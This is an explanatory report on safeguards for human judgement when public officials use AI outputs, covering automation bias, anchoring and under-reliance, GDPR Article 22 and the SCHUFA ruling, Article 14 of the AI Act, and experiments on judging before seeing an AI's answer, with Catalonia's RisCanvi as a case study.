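# Safeguards for human judgement in AI-assisted government decisions, and what they cost in efficiency

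## What counts as human judgement when officials use AI

Safeguards for human judgement are laws, procedures and office rules that aim to keep a public official in charge of a decision when software has already produced something close to an answer. Public authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) this way in places such as benefits offices, police stations, social care and job centres. An official still signs the decision, but the worry is that they may contribute nothing else. Proposed remedies include having officials record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, bringing in a second official, requiring written reasons, and testing whether reviewers catch deliberate mistakes. Most of these take time or money, and some can make decisions worse, because the software is sometimes right where the official would have been wrong.

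### Score, recommendation, summary, draft

AI output reaches the official's screen in four main forms. Each can settle a case early, as an invented example shows. Martin Keller, who has a back injury, applies for a mobility benefit for people who cannot walk 50 metres on most days. His forty-page file includes a physiotherapist's report that supports him and a note of a phone call in which he said that he walks to the corner shop "on good days". He has about one good day a week.

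Suppose the agency's model gives Keller's claim a score of 82 out of 100 for risk of overpayment. The official is now suspicious before opening the file, so the remark about the shop reads like an admission. The score also measures whether claims like this one tend to go wrong, while the rule depends on whether Keller can walk 50 metres. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes the same substitution in general terms, with need turned into a predicted cost and merit into a score before anyone makes a final decision. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a score that sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's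 own institutions.

A recommendation goes further and proposes the outcome, in this case refusal because the mobility test is not met. The official can close the case with one click. To disagree, she has to find the physiotherapist's report, work out where the software went wrong and perhaps write up her reasons.

An AI summary can mislead an official even though it recommends nothing. Keller's might read "claimant walks to local shop", leaving out the words "on good days" and any mention of the physiotherapist. An official who then thinks hard and honestly about the case will probably still refuse it, because the facts that would have changed her mind are missing. In *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the UK public sector, one participant described a similar near miss. A social worker had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment and found that it had "called out something completely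 different". The participant thought the client might have missed out on the right care plan if the social worker had not read it. This is a single second-hand anecdote, but the problem is general, because the reliable way to check a summary is to read the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

When AI drafts a refusal letter, it supplies the reasons too, and the official may only correct a date and soften a sentence before sending it. People often discover that their reasons are weak by writing them out, and an official who edits a draft skips that step. Drafts may also change what the official thinks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by over 100 experts, cites a study in which a chatbot's writing assistance moved both the opinions in the text and the writer's own opinions towards the model's.

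### Judgement and mere presence

An official has human agency in a case when she forms her own judgement on it and that judgement can change the outcome. She can meet either condition without meeting the other. A human in the loop need only take part before the decision takes effect, whether or not they exercise any judgement. The law has its own tests for distinguishing human agency from mere participation.

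Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax data and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and could in theory stop them, but the EDPS recounts that many passed them on without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Advisers in Polish job centres had roughly the opposite problem between 2014 and 2019, when they could form a judgement but were not always able to act on it. An algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

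*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls choices that only seem to give a person influence "pseudo-options". People appear to notice when they lack a real choice. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than participants who had one. An agency should not expect much vigilance from someone it puts in that position.

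It is hard to tell from outside whether officials are exercising their own judgement. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its output in 95% of cases. They may have done so because the tool is good, or because they had stopped thinking about its output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues that, in research generally, agreement with an AI does not show appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

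### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily and to discount evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues report evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They note that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Bengio and colleagues give only half of the result of one experiment they describe. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures against tables in company reports. The figures carried an AI label, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. Bengio and colleagues report that participants with the extra work rejected fewer figures and let more wrong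 ones through. These participants also rejected fewer figures that were right, so the extra work did not make them less accurate overall. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

Another result from the same experiment may matter more for government work. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the rules of the task to recognise. The mistake in Keller's case is of the second kind, since the software treated one good day a week as if it were most days.

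An AI label can sway experts too. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score attached. They independently varied whether the label credited the score to a person or to an AI, and whether the score was too harsh or too lenient. The participants were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was credited to an AI rather than a person. A benefits official given an unfairly harsh AI recommendation is in much the same position.

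Other studies found less evidence of automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, ran experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants, and found no significant difference between how far people followed an algorithm and how far they followed a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, so they may have been unusually wary. The front-line officials Snow interviewed for *From satisficing to artificing* mostly described combining the tool with their own judgement, less often avoiding it, and rarely deferring to it. Interviews are a weak test here, since few officials are likely to volunteer that they just click "accept". Still, automation bias seems to occur under particular conditions rather than being a fixed trait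 of people who use computers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, changed their answers after seeing advice less often than the American public did. The cadets responded to how confident the advice was, and much less to whether it came from a machine or a human analyst. Their training may explain this, though the study did not test the cause.

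Anchoring is a separate effect in which the first answer people see pulls their later judgements towards it. Suppose an official would have given a disabled claimant fourteen hours of home care a week, but the software's recommendation is six. She thinks six is far too low and doubles it to twelve, which seems generous to her but is still two hours less than she would have given on her own. Sterz and colleagues explain the mechanism with the example of a judge who sees a high score for reoffending and then selectively notices the facts that fit it. Because anchoring doesn't depend on trust in machines, warning officials that the software is fallible may do little to reduce it. Slow, deliberate thinking can counteract it, according to the research that Bengio and colleagues review.

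Under-reliance, rejecting AI advice that is correct, harms people too, so disagreeing more often does not necessarily improve officials' decisions. If a tool gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no claims right, an official who follows it blindly makes 10 mistakes. If she instead reverses 20 of its answers at random to show her independence, she will on average correct 2 errors and spoil 18 correct decisions, and finish with 26 mistakes.

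The best measurement of both faults together comes from people who help Americans apply for food stamps. In mid-2025 Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles a test of 45 multiple-choice questions on the programme's rules. A control group worked alone and scored 49%. The rest saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote these suggestions beforehand, instead of using a live chatbot, so that they could set the accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%. With the most accurate suggestions (96% or better), caseworkers scored 76%, though copying every suggestion would have scored at least 96%. On hard questions, they scored 65% even when every suggestion was correct, against 22% unaided. Yet wrong suggestions cut their accuracy on easy questions by two thirds.

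These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, and the questions were deliberately difficult, so the exact figures should not carry over to a benefits office. But the same pattern appeared in an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). People gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information, and put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

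### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. To meet these conditions in practice, officials need time, information, competence, authority and freedom from penalty for disagreeing.

Time is the most obvious of these. If managers set daily targets on the assumption that officials will read one paragraph instead of a forty-page file, guidance about careful review will not help. Officials also need information, which means the file itself and some idea of how often the tool fails and on what kinds of case. The software's explanations are a doubtful substitute. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of machine recommendations. When a wrong recommendation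 came with a simple, readable explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

Competence requires understanding the tool as well as the subject. In a 2023 study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, also in the EDPS's collection, accuracy fell at every level of experience when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Using AI can also weaken people's existing skills. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. An agency that relies on experienced staff to catch the software's errors may therefore be weakening their ability to do so.

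A reviewer has authority only if their disagreement takes effect. When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in Britain in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Penalties are subtler and can be informal. If an official overrides the software and turns out to be wrong, the mistake is visibly her own. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to file a report after each override may deter officials from overriding even when they should. Embarrassment can also discourage people from following AI recommendations. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on image concerns at work, found that workers relied less on these recommendations when others could see them doing it. The requirement should probably be that officials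 face no penalty for either following or overriding the software.

Meeting all of these conditions makes good review possible but does not guarantee it. Researchers at the European Commission tested 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than a biased one's, and that they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The policy scholar Ben Green doubts that people can do what oversight policies require of them.

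### Four questions for any safeguard

A decision involves human judgement if the official forms a judgement of their own. An opinion they recorded before the AI's output appeared is evidence of this, and so is a wrong recommendation they caught, but a signature is not.

The written rules only partly determine whether an official's judgement can change the outcome. It also depends on whether overrides stand in practice and what happens afterwards to the officials who make them.

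Telling whether decisions are better requires a standard of correctness, and experiments are designed to have one. Beck and colleagues had expert answers for every table, and two specialists confirmed each answer in the food-stamp test. Keller's claim has at most an appeal tribunal's ruling, and only if he appeals. When a decision is discretionary, there may be no right answer to compare it with. Relying on human judgement can also make decisions worse. Taking an excellent chatbot away from the Los Angeles caseworkers would guarantee that every answer was their own, but it would lower their accuracy by 27 percentage points. Someone might still want a person to decide, for reasons other than accuracy. Participants in *Fault Lines* opposed leaving decisions about benefits to AI, and one mentioned people's understanding of each other's circumstances.

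Ten extra minutes per claim adds up to nearly 17,000 hours a year for an agency that handles 100,000 claims, or the work of about ten full-time staff. If the agency does not hire them, claimants wait longer for a decision.

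## What the law asks of the human reviewer

An agency that cannot spare ten extra minutes per claim will want to know how little review the law allows. Suppose Laura Brandt, a fictional benefits official, approves 60 AI recommendations an hour. That gives her about a minute for each, which is enough to read a summary and click a button but not to go through the file. She has full authority to reject a recommendation and does so in about one case in a hundred. She is in the loop, but she probably uses her own judgement in very few cases. Whether that is lawful depends on where she works and on how a court would read words such as "solely" and "meaningful".

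### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency would normally rely on an authorising law, which must contain suitable safeguards. Because Martin Keller's mobility claim involves health data, the agency could automate it only if he also explicitly consented to the use of that data or a law allowed its use for reasons of substantial public interest.

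But if Brandt's click counts as human involvement, Article 22 does not apply, and Keller also loses the accompanying right to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the vast majority of AI deployments probably fall outside the rule in this way, and that the public may learn little about them. Adding a person who does almost nothing could therefore leave a claimant with fewer rights than full automation would.

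The EU's data protection authorities finalised guidelines in 2018 under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Brandt has the authority, but she cannot consider all the data in a minute, so under the guidelines her approvals look like automated decisions. However, the guidelines do not bind courts, and her agency could point to the one case in a hundred that she rejects as proof that she has real influence.

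The EDPS suggests a simpler approach. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should presume that the system is operating autonomously and design its oversight accordingly. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not an interpretation of the law, so Keller could not win a case by citing it.

### When the score is already the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with nominal human involvement in another way, by looking at what happens before the human gets involved. The ruling is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency in the case. It was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

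A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to delete some she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On the third condition, it relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court concluded that producing the score was itself an automated decision,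 because lenders drew "strongly" on the score and it played a "determining role".

The Court worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information that Article 22 cases require, and the bank generally would not have it. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

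Under the judgment, Brandt's involvement may not be enough if the recommendation effectively settles the case. But the Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", and an overall agreement rate can mislead. Suppose the software recommends refusing 10 claims out of 100 and approving the rest, and Brandt rejects one recommendation. Her override rate (the share of AI recommendations that officials change or reject) is 1% whichever one she rejects. If she rejects an approval, though, all 10 recommended refusals still stand. The finding about the banks concerned people with low scores, so an agency should calculate a separate override rate for recommended refusals.

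Even that count would not show why the refusals stood, just as the audit of VioGén could not show why Spanish police agreed with the tool so often. The Court did not need to consider how carefully any loan officer had worked.

It is also unclear how far the judgment applies within a single authority. The Court referred specifically to situations involving three parties, and part of its reasoning was that the bank did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. A benefits agency that runs its own model can find out how it reached a score. The agency could argue that this reasoning does not apply to it and that the only decision is the one Brandt makes, although the Court's broad reading of "decision" weighs against this argument.

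If the agency lost that argument, it would need a law authorising automated decisions. According to the Court, such a law must at least allow people to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision. Keller could then ask for a human review, but the reviewer might be a colleague of Brandt's who also has one minute per case.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed rewording it in a separate package of amendments. EU governments were still negotiating that package in April, when the Council of the European Union's *Presidency revised compromise text of the Digital Omnibus* (2026) went to delegations.

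### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 may not apply when a human is involved in a decision, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits and interpreting its output correctly. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and stop the system.

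The law also mentions automation bias by name. The supplier must enable the people who oversee the system to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. A training course or a notice on Brandt's screen might satisfy this duty, which does not require her to be free of the bias.

Brandt's software could therefore meet most of the list while she continues to review 60 cases an hour. Agencies must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A claimant might argue that "support" includes enough time, and that nobody can effectively oversee a forty-page case in a minute. But Article 14 sets no minimum time, and it would be hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular refusal, especially if people can reasonably disagree about the right answer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight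 Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that ordinary compliance testing cannot easily address a requirement for *effective* oversight.

Article 14 may not apply to some software, because the Act exempts certain systems that only perform a preparatory task, unless they profile people. The supplier of a tool that summarises files might claim this exemption, even though a summary that leaves out "on good days" could determine the outcome of Keller's case.

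Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The second person must therefore check every match, not just those on which the first person and the AI disagree. If a system produced 120 matches a day and a check took five minutes, the second check would add ten hours of work a day. Even though the two people verify the match separately, both may already know that the software considers it a match, which could bias them both towards confirming it.

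This rule has an exception, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in full. The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the most obvious areas for a government to use the technology, and a false match in them could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the safeguard may be missing where people would most want it.

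None of these duties binds Brandt's agency yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review reports that it moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement, benefits and remote biometric identification, so the two-person check is also delayed. The date for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028.

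### Do professionals correct a discriminatory system?

The hope behind Article 14 is that people who know about a system's faults, and have the power to override it, will correct at least some of them. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this in the hiring and lending experiment that the EDPS cites. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how the experiment worked.

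In February 2023, researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The participants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and decided how much of the return on a loan to pay back to the lender. The researchers used this behaviour to train models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. A "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality, which reduced its measured accuracy from about 92% to 84.5% in lending and by a similar amount in hiring.

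That summer 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. 460 of the professionals worked alone, 474 saw grades from the fair system and 477 saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that the generic system took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both groups with AI support could also see how each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade.

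Despite the warning, the professionals were no less likely to follow the generic system than the fair one, though they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The grades still changed who benefited. Participants working alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system, while the generic system led to discrimination against both women and Italian applicants. The fair system did not reduce nationality bias.

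Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take advice from software) rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either system completely than they did by making their own choices. An agency that checked only override rates could easily misread such a result, because the professionals rejected recommendations often enough to look independent while the system's bias still affected their choices.

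The experiment may understate what a conscientious official would do. The participants worked in business, earned about five euros each and had no legal duty to correct the system. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed, so rejecting a discriminatory recommendation out of fairness could cost them money. They also saw only the characteristics the researchers gave them, whereas an official with a file may know something important that the software missed. But Brandt has less time than most people would want for such a choice, and her targets may reward speed much as the experiment rewarded performance.

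The experiment suggests that awareness and an override button are not enough for the human oversight that Article 14 requires. Participants in the generic group could override the system and were warned that it could discriminate, but the warning did not identify which recommendations were wrong. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and regretted getting no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing this guidance and feedback, and continuously monitoring the decisions that people and AI make together.

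Agencies should also fix the software before asking officials to compensate for its flaws. The fair system reduced gender bias without anyone needing to spot biased recommendations, but it was less accurate and left the nationality bias in place.

### Britain, the United States and Australia

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act also reverses the European default by generally allowing an agency to automate a significant decision if it informs the person, lets them respond and contest the result, and offers human intervention. The Act keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use health data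 and other sensitive information.

The Act does not define "meaningful". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says that "human input needs to be meaningful", but Wilson and colleagues complain that research papers, suppliers and deployed systems rarely make clear how to achieve this. The regulator's general guidance on AI predates the Act but gives some idea. Under it, reviewers should actively check recommendations rather than routinely apply them, have the authority and competence to go against them, and weigh other relevant factors.

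Brandt has the authority, but her work looks routine. She spends a minute on each claim, including Keller's. Her agency might reply that many claims are simple, and that a minute is enough to confirm that the rent on a form matches the rent on a lease. That is reasonable for simple claims, but Keller's is not one of them. The Act sets no minimum time or override rate. Ministers can make regulations on whether particular kinds of review count as meaningful, which could settle the question for offices like hers.

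If Brandt's review did not count, the British agency could in many cases admit that the decision was automated and provide the safeguards. That may be better for claimants than paying Brandt to click through cases, if whoever handles their complaints has time to read the files.

The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued a policy on "high-impact" AI in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees those decisions. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, monitoring, staff training, suitable human oversight and a route to human review or appeal. If Brandt worked for a federal agency, her approval of every case would not exempt the agency from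 these requirements. The agency would have to decide for itself whether 60 cases an hour is suitable oversight, and its chief AI officer could waive a requirement in some circumstances. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, although states administer many American benefits.

Australia's guidance comes closer to calling for evidence that an official thought about the case. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability* advises government agencies to consider what records they will keep of the decision-maker's reasoning wherever a decision requires discretion and judgement, partly so that people can contest it. It also advises them to consider what the official needs to know about the AI's limitations and whether the official can override it. Brandt's records would currently show 60 clicks an hour and none of her reasoning. If she spent a minute writing a note on each case, her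 output would fall to 30 cases an hour. To keep up, she might paste in a standard sentence or let the software draft the note, and the file would contain reasoning that wasn't hers. The guidance does not specify when she should write the note. If she writes it after seeing the recommendation, even an honest note cannot show what she would have decided without it.

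## Catalonia's prison risk tool and judging before seeing the AI's answer

If Brandt wrote her note before the recommendation appeared, it would show what she thought of the case on her own. Under a judge-first rule, officials must record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, then look at the answer and make the final decision. In Catalonia's prisons, by contrast, staff use RisCanvi, a tool that rates how likely prisoners are to be violent or to reoffend, and they confirm or change its rating without first recording their own. Researchers have imitated this arrangement in experiments to test whether the order matters.

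### How staff use RisCanvi

RisCanvi, which means "risk change" in Catalan, has been in use since 2009. It estimates five risks: that a prisoner will harm himself, be violent in prison, break the terms of his sentence or temporary leave, commit any new offence after release, or commit a violent one. Staff use the ratings when deciding on temporary leave, transfers between prisons and parole.

Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each prisoner about every six months and enter their findings into the software. A short version of the assessment has ten factors and gives a rating of high or low. The full version has 43 factors and adds a middle rating. Staff use the full version when the short one gives a high rating or when the prisoner has committed a violent crime. The software applies fixed formulas to what staff enter and does no machine learning, so a good deal of human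 judgement goes into the rating, such as deciding whether a prisoner's drug use amounts to dependence.

About a hundred "validators" then decide whether the rating fits the information. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said that their decision matched the software's "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 report by Saura and Aragó in which officials disagreed with the tool 3.2% of the time. It also notes that a second person must approve any change to a rating. Disagreeing therefore takes more work than agreeing, which may account for some of the agreement.

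The prisoner has little chance of challenging the rating itself. AlgorithmWatch reports that judges see the decision as made by the prison administration, not the algorithm.

### What the 18% means

Critics of RisCanvi say that 18% of the people it flags as at risk of violent reoffending go on to reoffend violently. This share, called the positive predictive value, is one way to check whether staff agree with the tool so often because it is usually right.

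Researchers studied 648 people who left Catalan prisons in 2010 and followed them until the end of 2013. Martínez Garay (2016) reprints the numbers in *Errores conceptuales en la estimación de riesgo de reincidencia*. RisCanvi had rated 301 of the 648 as a high or moderate risk. Of those, 54 (18%) returned to prison for a violent offence and 247 did not.

The original study described the same results as excellent because RisCanvi had rated 54 of the 70 people who reoffended violently, or 77%, as a high or moderate risk. This measure, called sensitivity, helps in judging how many dangerous people the tool misses. But a parole official has a prisoner's rating and wants to know what that prisoner will do, so she needs the 18% figure.

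The ratings still distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. About 26% of the people rated high reoffended violently, compared with 12% of those rated moderate and 5% of those rated low. But roughly three out of four people rated high did not reoffend violently. Some of them may have stayed out of trouble because the rating led to treatment, which is one of the tool's purposes. Even so, an official who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably reoffend" has misread the rating. Agudo and colleagues say that staff do not see the tool's predictive value when they use it.

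The figures are also old, and the prison service has since adjusted the cut-off points to reduce false alarms. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan government, used data on people released in 2015 and counted only a high rating as a warning. By that measure, the full version flagged 28% of the people who went on to reoffend violently and 10% of those who did not, compared with 49% and 17% in the older data. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but the newer version seems to raise fewer false alarms and miss more people who reoffend violently. Officials who learned years ago to discount high ratings might now have more reason to doubt low ones.

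### Later audits and VioGén

Dribia found that RisCanvi was about as accurate as comparable tools abroad. Given one violent reoffender and one other former prisoner, both picked at random, the full version would rate the reoffender as the higher risk about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The auditors found no serious discrimination by sex, age or nationality in the full version. The short version more often missed the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30. The software had no documentation, and any change to it depended on one outside consultant.

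The audit recommended adopting a more modern model, publishing the code, and reporting on accuracy and bias at least every six months. None of its eight main recommendations would require staff to record their own view before seeing the rating. A separate audit, Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, tried to reverse-engineer the tool from outside. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who helped create RisCanvi, objected that Eticas had used data from 2015 and that the algorithm had changed substantially since (Euronews, 2024).

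In February 2025 the justice department was preparing a recalibrated version, which it expected to introduce that year. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) also reported that 79% of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid full assessment at the time, because nobody had done one or because it had expired. Having staff make their own judgement before seeing a rating would not address these missing assessments.

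VioGén, the Spanish police tool for domestic violence, raises the same concern about staff mostly agreeing with the software. Police ask the victim a series of questions and enter her answers, and the software gives a rating from no risk to extreme risk, which determines how much protection she gets. Auditors found 95% agreement with VioGén's ratings, almost exactly the rate Camps reported for RisCanvi. Accepting a VioGén rating that is too low may leave a woman without protection, whereas accepting a RisCanvi rating that is too high may lead to a prisoner being denied parole. The Spanish government announced significant changes to VioGén in January 2025 after criticism of its effectiveness, according to Spain in English's *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025), so agreement rates from before then describe an older version.

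Agreement rates for either tool don't show what staff would have decided without it. Researchers can find this out in an experiment by hiding the AI's answer from some people and making it wrong on purpose.

### Two experiments modelled on RisCanvi

Agudo and colleagues recruited 150 people in Spain through an online platform. Only 12 had worked or studied in justice. Each participant read three criminal cases: a homicide, a case of threats and a trespass. Each case had seven witness statements, which either all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low.

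They also saw what they believed was an AI's assessment. There was no AI, and the researchers had set the answers so that the first two were right and the third was wrong. One group gave its own judgement and then saw the AI's answer, with one button to confirm it and another to change it. The other group saw the AI's answer first and then gave its judgement. The table shows how many people in each group were right.

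| What the researchers measured | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person's own judgement, without the AI's answer on screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| AI right: person's own judgement, correct in both cases | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| AI wrong: person's answer when confirming or changing the AI's | 43.2% | 34.2% |

When the AI was wrong, people who had not yet seen its answer did far better than those who had, but when it was right they did worse by almost the same margin. The 35.1% counts only participants who got both cases right, so it is less alarming than it looks. Someone with a 60% chance of getting each case right would get both right 36% of the time. These participants could also still correct their answers after seeing the AI's good advice.

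The last row is the most relevant to a judge-first rule because it shows how accurate each group was after everyone had seen the wrong advice. The share of the judge-first group who were right fell from 66.2% to 43.2%. The group's remaining lead of nine points was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. The lead is even smaller when comparing each group's last answer, because participants who saw the AI first gave their own judgement afterwards, and 36.8% of them were right.

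Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer. Of the 74 who judged first, 32 ended with the right answer, 10 ended with the AI's answer, and 32 rejected the AI's answer but settled on "medium", which was also wrong. An agency that counted only overrides would have rated this group highly because 86% of its members rejected bad advice, even though more than half got the case wrong.

The second experiment was larger and simpler, with 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries and nine cases, three of which had wrong AI answers. The researchers removed the more ambiguous witness statements, so the verdict should have been obvious to anyone who read the rest. Participants gave their own ratings of the probability of guilt, from 0 (low) to 100 (high).

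Wrong advice still had an effect. When the evidence pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer put the probability of guilt at 18% on average, and people who had seen the wrong answer put it at 28%. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 80% and 71%. Most people in both groups evidently still leaned the right way, so the advice weakened their conclusions more than it reversed them.

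Correct advice made no significant difference this time. People who had seen it rated innocent defendants at 17 and guilty ones at 81, compared with 19 and 78 for people who had not. Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct support may help less than it seems to, while incorrect support does real damage. That may be true of cases as easy as these, where people hardly needed help, but it would be risky to assume the same of a forty-page benefits file or a prediction about someone's next four years.

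The benefit of judging first disappeared again at the end. With the wrong answers on screen, 31.3% of the judge-first group and 29.5% of the other group got all three of those cases right. About a fifth of the judge-first group and a quarter of the other group accepted at least one wrong answer. Neither difference was significant.

The participants were members of the public who didn't have to meet a prisoner and had no legal duty or career at stake. They judged whether someone had committed a crime, while RisCanvi's users estimate what someone will do. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the effect of judging before seeing the AI's answer than about how Catalan prison staff behave.

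### Why the first judgement is safer than the last

A judge-first rule protects an official's first judgement almost automatically, because the AI's answer cannot influence it while hidden. Once the answer appears, the official has to decide how much weight to give it. Participants in these experiments had no good way to do that, because nobody told them that the AI was wrong a third of the time.

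The screen design may have made things worse. After judging for themselves, participants had to confirm or change the AI's assessment. To go back to their own answer, they had to click "modify" and enter it again. This could explain why so many people with a correct first answer ended up in the middle, although the researchers did not test it.

An AI's answer has a fairly similar effect on specialists. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI model's estimate beside each image. The experts' final estimates gave the AI nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimates (0.44 against 0.55). All of them judged alone first, so the study shows how far people move from an opinion they have already given, but not whether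 the order matters.

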